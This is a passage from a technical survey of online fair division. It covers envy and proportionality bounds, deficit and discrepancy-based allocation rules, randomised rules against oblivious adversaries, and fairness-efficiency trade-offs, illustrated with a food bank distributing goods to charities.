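Kahana and colleagues show that the rule can perform badly before the last good arrives. Suppose two agents expect a million goods. The first 1,000 are each worth 1 to agent 1 and 0.1 to agent 2, and all later ones are worthless. The rule gives agent 2 a good that agent 1 values ten times as much only if f_21 exceeds f_12 by about ln 10/s. With 100 goods the required difference was 13.9, but with a million it is about 1,383, because s shrinks as the horizon grows. Each good adds only 1.1 to the actual difference, so agent 1 gets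 all 1,000 and agent 2's envy rises by 0.1 every round, to 100. That much envy is negligible after a million goods, but not after 1,000. The same happens for any horizon T, with envy growing in proportion to the round number t until at least round √T.

The usual remedy for an unknown horizon is to guess a small one and restart the rule with double the horizon each time the guessed number of goods has arrived. Kahana and colleagues object that a final-round guarantee then covers only the last round of each phase, and the goods may stop in the middle of one. However, the theorem's proof also covers the earlier rounds. It keeps the potential below 1 throughout a phase, so the envy that builds up during a phase of T goods is below 10√(T log n / n) at every round. If the first phase has at least n log n goods, adding up the phases shows that total envy is below 35√(t log n / n) at every later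 round t. Restarts therefore increase the bound by only a constant factor, provided that the food bank knows the largest possible value.

An algorithm that doesn't know the largest value in advance could measure all values in units of the largest so far, but then a single good can make the proof fail. In an example by Kahana and colleagues, agent 1 receives 100 goods, each worth 1 to her and nothing to agent 2, so f_12 is −100. A good worth 1,000 then arrives. In the new units f_12 is −0.1, and agent 1's penalty jumps before anyone has received the new good. With a horizon of 10,000, the potential rises by 68%, although the proof requires that it never rise.

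### Measuring shortfalls in missed goods

Kahana and colleagues avoid both problems with a rule that uses no information about the future. The rule tracks each agent's deficit, which is her shortfall from her proportional share of the goods so far, divided by her value for the best good that went to someone else. If she has no shortfall, her deficit is zero, however large her surplus.

Setting surpluses to zero makes the changing unit harmless. The value of an agent's largest missed good can only increase, and dividing a shortfall by a larger number makes it smaller. The exponential potential included a credit for surpluses, which vanished in the example.

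With two agents, the rule allocates each good so that the sum of the squared deficits is as small as possible. In the table, ties go to agent 1, and a negative shortfall is a surplus.

| Round | Value to agents 1 / 2 | Sum of squares if agent 1 / agent 2 gets it | Recipient | Shortfalls afterwards | Largest missed goods | Deficits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 4 | 0.25 / 0.25 | agent 1 | −2 / 2 | none / 4 | 0 / 0.50 |
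| 2 | 6 / 2 | 0.56 / 0.09 | agent 2 | 1 / 1 | 6 / 4 | 0.17 / 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 / 8 | 0.39 / 0.11 | agent 2 | 2 / −3 | 6 / 4 | 0.33 / 0 |
| 4 | 60 / 60 | 0.20 / 0.28 | agent 1 | −28 / 27 | 6 / 60 | 0 / 0.45 |
| 5 | 6 / 6 | 0.25 / 0.16 | agent 2 | −25 / 24 | 6 / 60 | 0 / 0.40 |
| 6 | 10 / 2 | 0.17 / 0.15 | agent 2 | −20 / 23 | 10 / 60 | 0 / 0.38 |

Good 4 is worth far more than any earlier good. Agent 2 doesn't get it and falls short by 27, but her deficit is only 0.45 because it is measured as a fraction of the missed good's value. The rule then gives her the next goods, even one that agent 1 values five times as much as she does, because agent 1 has a surplus.

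On the sequence where the exponential rule failed, this rule alternates between the agents. Agent 2 values every good at 0.1, so missing one adds as much to her deficit as missing a good worth 1 adds to agent 1's. Her envy never exceeds 0.1.

### Two conditions on each round

The proof compares the rule's choice with n reference choices, one for each possible recipient. It needs two conditions to hold for every deficit in every round. Let Δ(k) be an upper limit on the change in the deficit if agent k gets the good. Each Δ(k) must lie between −1 and 1.

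1. The n changes add up to at most zero, so the deficit does not drift upwards on average.
2. Their squares add up to at most a constant σ², so the deficit cannot swing too widely.

To check the conditions for proportionality, take an agent who values the new good at x. Let w be x divided by the larger of x and her largest missed good so far, so w is at most 1. If she misses the good, her proportional share rises by x/n and her deficit by at most w/n. If she gets it, her shortfall drops by (1 − 1/n)x, which lowers her deficit by at least (1 − 1/n)w, or to zero if that comes first. She misses the good under n − 1 of the n choices and gets it under the other, so the changes add up to (n − 1)w/n − (1 − 1/n)w = 0. Their squares add up to w²(n − 1)/n, which is less than 1, so σ² = 1 is enough.

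The two conditions are not specific to goods. Kahana and colleagues also apply them to public decisions, such as which project a city should fund, where one choice can benefit several agents. In this setting, the reference choices are the agents' favourite projects.

### The minimum is at most the average

If a deficit z changes by Δ, its square changes by 2zΔ + Δ², and cutting the deficit off at zero can only reduce its square. Averaged over the n possible recipients, the first term is at most zero by the first condition, and the second is at most (n − 1)/n² by the calculation above. The sum of squares over all n agents therefore rises by at most (n − 1)/n on average. The rule picks the recipient that gives the lowest sum, so the actual rise is no larger than this average. The sum starts at zero, so after t goods it is at most t(n − 1)/n, and no deficit can exceed the square root of this.

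The argument does not depend on which round is last, so the bound holds after every good arrives. Like the proof for the exponential rule, the argument also works against an adaptive adversary.

With many agents, the sum of squares can stay small while one agent does very badly, as long as the others do well. For a thousand agents and a million goods, it guarantees that fewer than 100 agents have deficits above 100, but one of them could have a deficit of almost 1,000. Minimising only the largest deficit doesn't solve this, as the greedy rules showed. If several agents have deficits just below the largest, an adversary can send a good they all want, and all but one of them will fall further behind.

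Kahana and colleagues therefore use a potential with an adjustable power p, the sum of (z² + 4p²)^p over all m deficits that the rule tracks. A higher p puts more weight on the largest deficits. With p = 1 the potential is the sum of squares plus a constant. The added 4p² keeps the function from curving too sharply when a small deficit changes by as much as 1. This lets them repeat the argument with a Taylor expansion, in which the first condition again removes the first-order term and the second limits what remains. The p-th root of the potential starts at 4p²m^(1/p) and rises by at most 2√e · pσ²m^(1/p)/n per round. Adding up the rounds, they conclude that after t goods no deficit exceeds

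c_t = m^(1/p) · √(4p² + 2√e · pσ²t/n).

For proportionality, m = n. The value of p is chosen to be 1 for two agents and log n for three or more. With p = log n, the factor m^(1/p) equals e, and the whole bound is of order √(t log n / n) once t is at least about n log n.

For two agents and 100 goods, the formula gives 26, so neither agent is short by more than 26 times her largest missed good. For comparison, an agent who received nothing would be short by at most 50 times that good. Much of the 26 comes from slack in the general proof, and the direct calculation with squares gives √50, or about 7.1, for the same rule. The next table compares the two bounds for larger cases, where the formula and the sum of squares belong to different rules.

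| Agents | Goods | Bound from the formula | Bound from the sum of squares | Agent who gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 26 | 7.1 | 50 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 237 | 95 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2,369 | 949 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 412 | 999 | 1,000 |

For ten charities, the plain sum of squares has the better guarantee. The higher power pays off only when there are many more agents.

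The earlier lower bound shows that growth with √t is unavoidable. For the smallest case, Kahana and colleagues computed the exact limit by working backwards from the positions in which the allocator has lost. With two agents and values of at most 1, an allocator can keep both shortfalls at or below 1 for nine goods, but the best adversary can push one above 1 with the tenth. The simpler adversary used to prove the general lower bound needed 33 goods to do this.

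Each round of the rule takes a number of steps proportional to n. Each agent's deficit has only two possible new values, depending on whether she gets the good. The allocator can therefore compute the potential once as if everyone missed the good, then find the potential for each possible recipient by replacing only that agent's term.

### Envy between pairs

To limit envy instead, the rule tracks a deficit for every ordered pair of agents. Agent i's deficit towards j is her envy of j divided by her value for her favourite good in j's bundle. If j gets a new good, the deficit rises by at most w, where w is now measured against i's favourite good in j's bundle. If i gets the new good, the deficit falls by at least w or to zero. If anyone else gets it, the deficit does not change. The changes again add up to zero, and their squares add up to at most 2. There are n(n − 1) pairs, so the bound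 is still of order √(t log n / n), but each round takes about n² steps.

Not knowing when the goods will stop raises the multiplier in the bound. For two agents and 100 goods, the sum of squares limits envy to 14.1 times the largest good in the other bundle, while the exponential rule limited it to 12.4 times the largest possible value. For ten agents and a million goods, the multiplier is about 4,700 in the formula by Kahana and colleagues, compared with 1,342 for the exponential rule. But the newer bound holds after every round, and the largest good in the other bundle may be worth much less than the largest possible value.

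A single huge good can still make the guarantee very weak. Suppose two agents both value the first good at 1,000 and every later one at 1. If agent 2 doesn't get the first good, the bound measures her shortfall in units of 1,000 from then on. She could receive nothing for nearly two million rounds before her shortfall exceeded the bound from the sum of squares. The rule does much better than the guarantee requires, because it gives her each of the next 1,000 goods, after which the two agents hold goods of equal value.

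### A multiple of one good is not EFc

These bounds limit envy to c times the value of one good. EFc is stricter because it allows only c goods to be removed, and the others may be worth far less than the best one. Suppose charity A has nothing, and charity B holds one crate that A values at 10 and thirty that A values at 0.1 each. A's envy is 13, or 1.3 times the value of the best crate, but eliminating it requires removing all 31 crates. PROPc is likewise stricter than a bound of c times the value of the largest missed good.

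The allowance has to grow in either case, since Neoh and Teh rule out every fixed number of goods. Whether an uninformed rule can achieve true EFc with c of order √t is still open. Kahana and colleagues use the value of the best good as the unit of envy because it never falls. The obvious approach to true EFc would be to divide envy by the average value of the c best goods in the envied bundle, but this average can fall as c grows and smaller goods enter it. If the bundle holds goods worth 10, 4 and 1 and the envious agent has nothing, her envy is 15. Dividing by the average gives 1.5 for c = 1, 2.1 for c = 2 and 3 for c = 3. The deficit doubles although no good has changed hands, and the proof doesn't work with such jumps.

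They do achieve true EFc if the allocator knows in advance which values can occur, though not how often or in what order. For each pair of agents i and j and each possible value v, the rule computes the number of goods in j's bundle that i values at v or more, minus the number of such goods in i's own bundle. If none of these differences exceeds k, the allocation is EFk. This is because, once the k goods i values most are removed from j's bundle, i likes her own best good at least as much as the best one left, her second-best at least as much as the next, and so on. If this failed at the r-th good, then for some v, j's bundle would have at least k + r goods that i values at v or more and i's would have at most r − 1, a difference of at least k + 1.

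Each count changes by at most one per round, so the two conditions hold without any changing unit. With L possible values there are n(n − 1)L counts to track, and c is of order √(t log(nL) / n). If ten charities score crates from 1 to 5, the formula gives about 5,500 after a million crates, when the average charity holds 100,000. The method doesn't work for arbitrary values, because nobody can list them beforehand.

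### When the past fades

All these bounds grow with time because an old shortfall counts as much as a new one. A food bank might care more about the past few weeks, since food that a charity missed a year ago is weak evidence of who is hungry now.

Checking only a fixed number of recent rounds can miss a shortfall that grows over time. Kahana and colleagues give an example in which goods worth 1, 0.3 and 0.3 to both agents arrive repeatedly. Agent 1 always gets the good worth 1, and agent 2 gets the other two. In any three consecutive rounds, agent 2 receives 0.6 of a total of 1.6, which is only 0.2 less than half. But these shortfalls add up, and after 3,000 goods she is 200 short of half the total value.

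Discounting avoids the sharp cut-off. Each round multiplies the weight of all earlier goods by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so old shortfalls shrink gradually. The sum of squared deficits is therefore multiplied by γ² before each new good adds to it, and it settles below a fixed level. Kahana and colleagues prove that the bound on every deficit becomes a constant, given by their formula with t replaced by 1/(1 − γ²) and a leading factor of e. The table shows this bound for two agents.

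| γ | Goods until a weight halves | Bound from the formula | Bound from the sum of squares | Agent who gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 25 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 78 | 15.8 | 500 |

For γ = 0.9, the formula allows a larger shortfall than an agent would have if she received nothing, so it is useful only when old shortfalls are discounted more slowly. The sum of squares does better in all three cases. With γ = 0.99, no agent's discounted shortfall exceeds five times her largest missed good, no matter how many goods arrive. But an agent who fell behind long ago loses most of her claim to compensation, because only a thousandth of her old shortfall still counts after 690 more goods.

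## How much does randomness help when the sequence is fixed beforehand?

An oblivious adversary, which must fix the sequence beforehand, can still predict every move of a deterministic rule. *Discrepancy Theory* (2026), a monograph on balancing problems, points out that this restriction therefore weakens the adversary only against randomised algorithms. The potential rules of the last two sections are deterministic, so their envy can grow like √T even on fixed sequences.

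Randomising doesn't help either if the guarantee must hold for every outcome of the coin tosses. Chen and Long (*Randomized Online Fair Division*, 2026) turn any random rule with such a guarantee into a deterministic one by giving each good to the lowest-numbered agent who has some chance of getting it. The random rule could have produced the same allocation, so the deterministic rule has the same guarantee. The guarantees below therefore allow a small probability of failure, δ. All logarithms are natural unless marked otherwise.

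### Envy as a running sum

Spencer's game of adding or subtracting lists of numbers is now called vector balancing. The lists are vectors, and the discrepancy is the largest absolute value of any entry in the running total. With two agents, each good is represented by the pair of values the agents place on it, which is added if agent 1 gets the good and subtracted if agent 2 does. The first entry of the total is then how much agent 1 prefers her own bundle to agent 2's, and the second is how much agent 2 envies agent 1.

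| Good | Value to agents 1 / 2 | Recipient | Running total | Envy of agents 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 / 0.8 | agent 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 / 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 / 0.5 | agent 2 | (−0.4, 0.3) | 0.4 / 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 / 0.8 | agent 1 | (0.2, 1.1) | 0 / 1.1 |
| 3, other choice | 0.6 / 0.8 | agent 2 | (−1, −0.5) | 1 / 0 |

Good 3 is bad for the allocator because its vector is perpendicular to the total (−0.4, 0.3). By Pythagoras, the squared length of the total rises from 0.25 to 1.25 whoever gets the good. In vector balancing, an adaptive adversary can send a perpendicular vector of length 1 in every round, so the total has length √T after T rounds. An oblivious adversary has to choose good 3 without knowing what the total will be.

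In *Online Vector Balancing and Geometric Discrepancy* (2019), Bansal, Jiang and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could use this to keep the discrepancy down to a power of log T, and noted that the answer would matter for envy too. Alweiss, Liu and Sawhney (2020), in *Discrepancy Minimization via a Self-Balancing Walk*, gave a very simple algorithm that does. Let w be the running total and v the new vector, scaled to length at most 1. The algorithm adds v with probability

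1/2 − (w · v)/(2c),

and otherwise subtracts it. Here w · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and c = 30 log(nT/δ), where n is the number of entries. If the two vectors are at right angles, the choice is a fair coin toss. If adding v would lengthen the total more than subtracting it, the algorithm is more likely to subtract it.

Suppose two agents value every good equally, so only agent 1's lead in goods matters. When that lead is d goods, w · v equals d after scaling, and the squared lead changes by 1 − 2d²/c on average in the next round. With fair coin tosses, the average squared lead would grow by 1 every round, and the typical lead after T goods would be about √T. Here the average squared lead never exceeds c/2. For 10,000 goods and δ = 0.01, c is 435 and the typical lead is at most about 15.

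The constant c must be large because the formula gives a probability only while w · v stays between −c and c. Alweiss and colleagues compare the total with a normal distribution whose spread in any direction is of order √c. The chance of leaving the permitted range in a given round then falls exponentially with c, so a c of order log(nT/δ) is enough for all T rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, every entry stays between −c and c throughout.

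The walk's guarantee is much weaker than the typical result. Once the scaling for two agents is undone, it limits envy to about 615 for 10,000 goods, whereas the exponential potential rule guarantees at most 125 against any adversary. For a million goods, the walk has the better guarantee, about 810 compared with 1,250 for the potential rule.

### Where envy and discrepancy part ways

*Optimal Online Discrepancy Minimization* (2023) proves that the best possible order for vector balancing is √(log T). The proof represents every sequence the adversary could send, rounded to a fine grid, as a path through an enormous tree. The algorithm draws a plus or minus sign for every branch before the first vector arrives, then follows the adversary's path and reads off the signs. The paper shows that the signs can be drawn so that the total along any one path has a typical size that does not depend on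 T, with large totals as rare as under a normal distribution. The largest entry over T rounds is then of order √(log T).

The tree has far too many branches to store, so the proof does not give a practical method. *Optimal Online Discrepancy Minimization in Linear Time* (2026) addresses the running time for vector balancing.

With more than two agents, plus and minus signs are not enough to record who gets each good. Multicolour discrepancy instead gives each vector one of n colours and aims to keep the sums of any two colours close. If each colour represents an agent, a bound on discrepancy also bounds envy. Halpern and colleagues extend the √(log T) bound to any fixed number of colours. They generalise the tree so that each branch has a set of vectors to choose from, instead of one vector and its negative. This lets them split goods in unequal proportions, so they can allocate by repeated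 two-way splits. For three agents, one split sends about two thirds of the goods to agents 1 and 2 and the rest to agent 3, and a second split divides the two thirds between agents 1 and 2. Each split passes on at most two thirds of the imbalance from the split above it and adds some of its own, so the total imbalance is at most three times that of a single split.

One lower bound for envy reuses the adaptive adversary of Benade and colleagues. For m goods, that adversary needs at most 2^m sequences, and against any deterministic rule at least one of them produces envy close to √m. If there are T goods in total and m = log₂ T, there are at most T such sequences. An oblivious adversary can pick one at random and make the remaining goods worthless, and it picks a bad sequence with probability at least 1/T. Therefore, for any r below 1, no algorithm can guarantee on every sequence that envy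 stays below the order of (log T)^(r/2) with probability above 1 − 1/T. With a million goods, only about 20 have any value in this construction, so it forces little envy.

The next table gives the order of the best possible bounds for a fixed number of agents, ignoring the small gap between r and 1.

| How the values arise | Multicolour discrepancy | Maximum envy |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive adversary | √T | √T |
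| Oblivious adversary | √(log T) | √(log T) |
| Independent draws from one distribution | between √(log T / log log T) and √(log T) | constant |

Discrepancy and envy behave differently in the last row, where every agent's value for every good is an independent draw from the same distribution. A sequence of random vectors will sooner or later include a run of about log T / (2 log log T) that are nearly at right angles to the running total, which then grows whichever signs are chosen. A large surplus counts as a failure for discrepancy but not for envy, so an allocator can limit envy by giving each good to the agent who values it most, which tends to leave everyone preferring her own bundle.

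This rule alone can leave envy of order √T, because the distribution may depend on T. If the values barely vary, picking the agent who values a good most is little better than picking one at random. Halpern and colleagues therefore use a different rule for the last n(n − 1)/2 · √T log T goods. They ignore the values of these goods and give each one to the least envied of the agents who have received relatively few goods in this second phase. Envy is then at most c + 1 with probability 1 − O(T^(−c/2)), for any fixed whole number c. For two agents and a million goods, the second phase uses about 14,000 goods. For ten agents it uses more than 600,000, and if there are only 10,000 goods, it needs more goods than there are.

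### How bad luck limits uniform allocation

Low envy does not ensure a fair share, and no algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of PROP1 against an adaptive adversary. Choo and colleagues showed that when the sequence is fixed beforehand, giving each good to a uniformly random agent achieves a fraction of PROP1 of order 1/log(n/δ) for all agents at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of the number of goods.

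Chen and Long give an example in which the lottery does no better. Suppose 1,000 charities each want a different set of 5,000 goods and nothing else. On average, each charity receives five of the goods it wants, but it has about a 0.7% chance of receiving none. The chance that at least one charity gets nothing it wants is therefore 99.9%. Adding one good it wants would bring that charity to a fifth of its share.

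The Like rule draws only among the agents who value a good, so if no two charities value the same good, each gets everything it values. Neoh and Teh prove that if at most κ of the n agents want any one good, Like's guarantee is of order n/(κ log(n/δ)), capped at 1, and that this is the best possible order for the rule. If each good interests only two charities out of 1,000, the guarantee is a constant. If every charity places some value on every good, however small, Like is the same rule as the uniform lottery.

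Neither rule depends on past allocations, so a charity that missed the last twenty goods has the same chance of receiving the next one as a charity that received them.

### Deficit Allocation

*Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* (Cohen, Teh and Wooldridge, 2026) gives such a charity better odds with a rule called Deficit Allocation. The rule keeps a separate account for each agent at each scale of value (such as 1 to 2, 2 to 4 or 4 to 8). Each account records a deficit, which starts at zero.

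1. When a good arrives, find the scale of its value for every agent who wants it. Each of these agents has a weight that depends on her deficit y at that scale.
2. Choose the recipient at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. If q agents want the good, add 1/q to the deficit of each, at the scale where she values it. Then reduce the recipient's deficit by 6, or to zero if it was less than 6.

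The weight is exp(H(y)/3), where H(y) = (4/3)^y − 1. It is almost flat for small deficits and then climbs steeply. The table shows the case where two charities value every good at the same scale and one misses several in a row.

| Goods missed in a row | Deficit | Weight | Chance of getting the next good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.42 | 59% |
| 10 | 5 | 2.92 | 74% |
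| 15 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 93% |
| 20 | 10 | 267 | 99.6% |

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of a deficit of y or more is at most exp(−H(y)). This bound is one in 19 million for a deficit of 10 and one in 19 trillion for a deficit of 12. The proof has to consider many deficits jointly because a charity with a large deficit may be competing with others whose deficits are just as large. To make it unlikely that any of the n agents has a deficit of y or more, (4/3)^y needs to be only of order log(n/δ), so y is of order log log(n/δ).

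The separate scales prevent a stream of cheap goods from cancelling the claim of an agent who has missed an expensive one. They also keep the total loss under control. Within a scale, values differ by less than a factor of two, so counting goods is nearly as good as adding up their values. Each scale is worth half as much as the one above, so an agent's deficits over all scales add up to only a few times her most valuable good multiplied by a typical deficit. PROP1 allows her to add her best missed good, which turns this loss into a fraction of her share. With probability at least 1 − δ, everyone gets at least 1/(12 + 4B) of PROP1, where

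B = log(1 + 2 log(2n/δ)) / log(4/3).

The bound does not depend on the number of goods, and the rule can be run without knowing that number or δ. As with Like, the fraction improves by a factor of n/κ if at most κ agents want any one good.

The rule must use the sizes of the values as well as the history. Cohen and colleagues consider rules that use only which agents want each good. They draw each agent's value for each good independently at random, either high or very low. Such a rule treats an agent's high-value and low-value goods alike, so with probability above δ some agent gets none of her high-value goods. Over a wide range of δ, these rules cannot improve on the order 1/log(n/δ).

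A refined version uses narrower scales and smaller reductions. For any fixed ε, it gives every agent at least a 1 − ε fraction of her proportional share, minus a multiple of log log(n/δ) times the value of her most valuable good. So if no single good is large compared with anyone's share, every agent receives nearly all of her share, even before adding any goods she missed.

Deficit Allocation can give an agent slightly less than her proportional share on average. Suppose good 1 is worth 1 to both agents, and good 2 is worth 1 to agent 1 and 100 to agent 2. If agent 1 misses good 1, her deficit raises her chance of getting good 2 to 51.3%. If agent 2 misses good 1, her deficit is tiny compared with good 2's value to her, so her chance of getting good 2 stays close to 50%. Overall, agent 2 has a 49.4% chance of getting good 2, and her expected total is 49.9, while her proportional share is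 50.5.

### One win in every k visits

Chen and Long's rule, Ordered Scale Quota, avoids that bias. It offers each good to the agents in a fixed order but randomly skips agents, so that agent j considers the good with probability k/(n + k − j). For each scale of value, the rule divides the goods an agent considers into groups of k and secretly draws one winning position at random in each group. The agent keeps the good that lands in that position. Any other good moves on to the next agent, and if nobody keeps it, a uniform lottery decides who gets it.

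With ten agents and k = 6, agent 1 considers a good with probability 6/15 and then keeps it with probability 1/6, so her overall chance of keeping it is 1/15. Agent 2 is offered the good with probability 14/15 and then considers and keeps it with probability 1/14, which also gives 1/15, as it does for every other agent. The good reaches the lottery with probability 1/3, which adds 1/30 to each agent's chance and brings the total to 1/10. Each agent's expected value therefore equals her proportional share, and she envies nobody in expectation.

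The groups limit bad luck, because an agent wins exactly one good in every complete group of k visits. Other goods in the group may be worth more than the one she wins, but only by a factor less than the scale's width. Chen and Long use scales of width q = (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.62, instead of 2. Unfinished groups leave at most k − 1 forwarded goods at each scale, and her best missed good makes up for these, as it does for the deficits in the other rule.

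With k of order (log n)², they guarantee a fraction of PROP1 that tends to 1/q, or about 0.38, as n grows, with probability at least 1 − n^(−c) for any fixed c. The worst-off agent's fraction in each outcome, averaged over the coin tosses, also tends to at least 1/q. For the uniform lottery, that average shrinks like 1/log n on its worst sequence. Cohen and colleagues had asked whether any algorithm could keep the average above a positive constant, and this result shows that one can. Whether a constant above 0.38 is possible remains open.

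The next table puts a failure probability of 1% into the formulas from the proofs, for goods that everyone may want.

| Agents | Uniform lottery | Deficit Allocation | Ordered Scale Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.020 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.044 | 0.016 | 0.30 |

Deficit Allocation has the weakest guarantee in every row of the table. Its guarantee becomes better than the lottery's only when n/δ exceeds about 10³³, and better than Ordered Scale Quota's only if δ is much smaller than any fixed power of 1/n. Cohen and colleagues chose the constants to make the proof work, so the rule may perform far better than its guarantee. On present evidence, though, Ordered Scale Quota is the better choice for an allocator who wants a PROP1 guarantee.

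### Why envy-freeness up to one good stays out of reach

Randomness helps much less with EF1. Chen and Long show why with a sequence that depends on two hidden coin tosses. One determines which of two agents is the target, and the other determines whether a third good arrives.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3, if it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Other agent | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Suppose agent 1 gets good 1 and turns out to be the target. If she also gets good 2 and nothing more arrives, agent 2 has nothing while agent 1 has two goods that agent 2 wants, so EF1 fails completely. If agent 2 gets good 2 instead, the allocation reaches only a tenth of EF1 whoever gets good 3. If agent 2 gets it, agent 1 values her own bundle at 1 and agent 2's at 10 after one good is removed. If agent 1 gets it, agent 2 values her own bundle at 0.1 and agent 1's at 1 after one good is removed.

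The allocator must guess whether a third good will come, so any deterministic rule fails on at least one of the four equally likely sequences. A random rule is a mixture of deterministic ones, so on some fixed sequence it succeeds with probability at most 3/4. Replacing 10 with a larger number rules out smaller fractions of EF1 in the same way. For n agents, this bound becomes (n + 1)/(2n), which is 55% for ten agents.

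Cohen and colleagues combine many such guesses in one sequence, which makes the success probability fall exponentially with the number of agents n, as e^(−Ω(n)). The result holds for any positive fraction of EF1, even if the algorithm knows how many goods will arrive. Their explicit bound falls below 1 only when there are nearly 200,000 agents, so for any ordinary group of charities, the limit of just over one half is more informative.

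EFX is harder still, even if all agents agree on the values. Chen and Long use goods worth 1, 10, 110, 1,210 and so on, each worth ten times all the earlier ones together, and stop the sequence at a random point. Whenever a good goes to an agent who already holds something, removing her least valuable good leaves the new one, which is worth at least ten times anyone else's bundle. The allocation can therefore exceed a tenth of EFX only in rounds where the recipient had nothing before, which happens at most once per agent. With ten agents and 1,000 possible stopping points, some sequence limits the chance of exceeding a tenth of EFX to 1%, and adding more stopping points brings that chance arbitrarily close to zero.

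Randomness can be of little help even when the sequence is short. With n goods, giving one to each agent satisfies EFX. Cohen and colleagues prove that with n + 1 goods, the probability of achieving EFX can fall to 1/n!, which is about one in 3.6 million for ten agents. Their sequence is based on a hidden random order of the agents. For every t below n, good t has to go to the agent in position t, but her identity is revealed only when the next good arrives. The algorithm must therefore guess one agent out of n, then one out of n − 1, and so on. PROP1 is trivial in this case because giving the first n goods to different agents is enough.

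The limit is milder for the maximin share. For any algorithm, there are sequences on which the probability of giving everyone any positive fraction of her maximin share is at most 3/4 if n is even, and at most 5/6 if n is odd. These sequences must contain goods that are large compared with an agent's proportional share. Without such goods, the refined version of Deficit Allocation gives everyone nearly her full maximin share with high probability, because the maximin share is never more than the proportional share.

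### What Like guarantees about envy

Envy-freeness becomes attainable on fixed sequences if more goods may be removed. Cohen and colleagues prove that under Like, with probability at least 1 − δ, every agent's bundle is worth at least 1 − ε times what remains of any other bundle after removing k goods, if

k ≥ (2/ε) log(n(n − 1)/δ).

For ten agents, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this gives k = 183, regardless of how many goods arrive. The uniform lottery has the same guarantee.

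The proof takes two agents, i and j, and sorts the goods that i wants from most to least valuable. The goods may have arrived in a different order, but the sequence is fixed and the draws are independent, so reordering them doesn't change the probabilities. Agent i is at least as likely as j to receive each of these goods. As the proof goes down the list, the number of goods j has received minus 1/(1 − ε) times the number i has received therefore tends to fall. The probability that this difference ever exceeds k is at most exp(−εk/2). If it never does, i holds enough goods at every level of value to match j's goods once j's k best are removed, and adding up the levels gives the guarantee. The argument fails against an adaptive adversary, who can make each good's value depend on who won the earlier draws.

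Like cannot guarantee fewer removals in general. Cohen and colleagues divide the agents into pairs and send each pair many goods that only its two members want. With enough pairs, one of them will get very uneven draws, so k must grow with log(n/δ). Balanced Like would satisfy EF1 on the same goods, since all values are 0 or 1. Nobody knows whether a rule that uses the history could require fewer removals for arbitrary values.

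Envy, measured as a difference in value, can be higher under Like than under the uniform lottery. Neoh and Teh compare the two on the same fixed sequence. Their bound for Like depends on the sum of each good's squared value divided by the number of agents who want it, while their bound for the lottery has n in place of that number. If at most κ agents want any one good, Like's expected maximum envy can be of order √(T/κ), compared with √(T/n) for the lottery, ignoring logarithms.

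Suppose 10,000 goods arrive, and the same two of 100 charities value every good at 1, while the rest want none of them. Under Like, the two charities' bundles typically differ by around 100 goods, because every good goes to one or the other. Under the lottery they differ by about 14, because 98% of the goods go to charities that don't want them, which leaves each of the two with about 100 goods instead of 5,000.

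## Can allocations be both fair and efficient as goods arrive?

The lottery in the last example kept envy low by giving most of the goods to charities that didn't want them. A limit on envy allows this kind of waste because it only compares the agents' bundles with each other.

Suppose two agents share 100 goods. Half are worth 1 to agent 1 and 0.1 to agent 2, and the values are reversed for the other half. If each agent gets 25 goods of each kind, neither envies the other, and each bundle is worth 27.5 to its owner. Giving every good to the agent who values it most also leaves no envy, and raises the value of each bundle to 50. But this rule favours agents who report larger numbers. If every good is worth 1 to agent 1 and 1/2 to agent 2, agent 2 gets nothing.

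### Measuring efficiency

Pareto efficiency is a yes-or-no test, so Benadè and colleagues use a graded version. An allocation is α-Pareto efficient if no other allocation gives every agent at least 1/α times her current value and some agent more than that. The even split above is 0.55-Pareto efficient, because 27.5/0.55 = 50. A guarantee can hold ex post, for every allocation the algorithm may produce, or only ex ante, for the agents' expected values. The uniform lottery is 1/n-Pareto efficient ex ante, since each agent expects 1/n of her total value for the goods and no allocation can give her more than that total.

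Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the agents' values for their own bundles. It is zero if any agent's bundle is worth nothing to her, and multiplying all of one agent's values by a constant does not change which allocation maximizes it. Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2016 that when all goods are present at the start, the allocation with the highest Nash welfare is both EF1 and Pareto efficient. This allocation is hard to compute. The best fast algorithm, from *A Better-than-$e^{1/e}$ Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (2026), comes within a factor just below 1.445 of the highest Nash welfare.

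Benadè and colleagues ask how much efficiency is compatible with vanishing envy under four assumptions about where the values come from.

| Source of the values | What the allocator must know | Best envy guarantee | Best Pareto efficiency alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive adversary | nothing | about √(T/n) in expectation | 1/n, ex ante |
| Oblivious adversary | nothing | vanishing | 1/n, ex ante |
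| Random types of good, with values that may be correlated between agents | each type's probability and its value to each agent | for each pair, EF1 or probably no envy | full, ex post |
| Independent draws from one distribution | whether all values are the same | EF1 or probably no envy | full, ex post |

### Why the worst case forces a choice

Against either adversary, no algorithm with vanishing envy can guarantee more efficiency than the lottery. This includes the exponential potential rule.

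The proof uses the opening example, with all of agent 1's favourite goods arriving first. Suppose there are a million goods and the algorithm keeps envy at or below 1,000. The limit must already hold halfway through, because all later goods may be worthless. Agent 2 values each of the first 500,000 goods at 0.1, so agent 1 can receive at most 255,000 of them, 10,000 more than agent 2. In the second half, agent 1's lead offsets some of its envy, so agent 2 can receive up to 305,000 of the remaining 500,000. The two bundles are then worth 274,500 and 329,500 to their owners, although each could have been worth 500,000.

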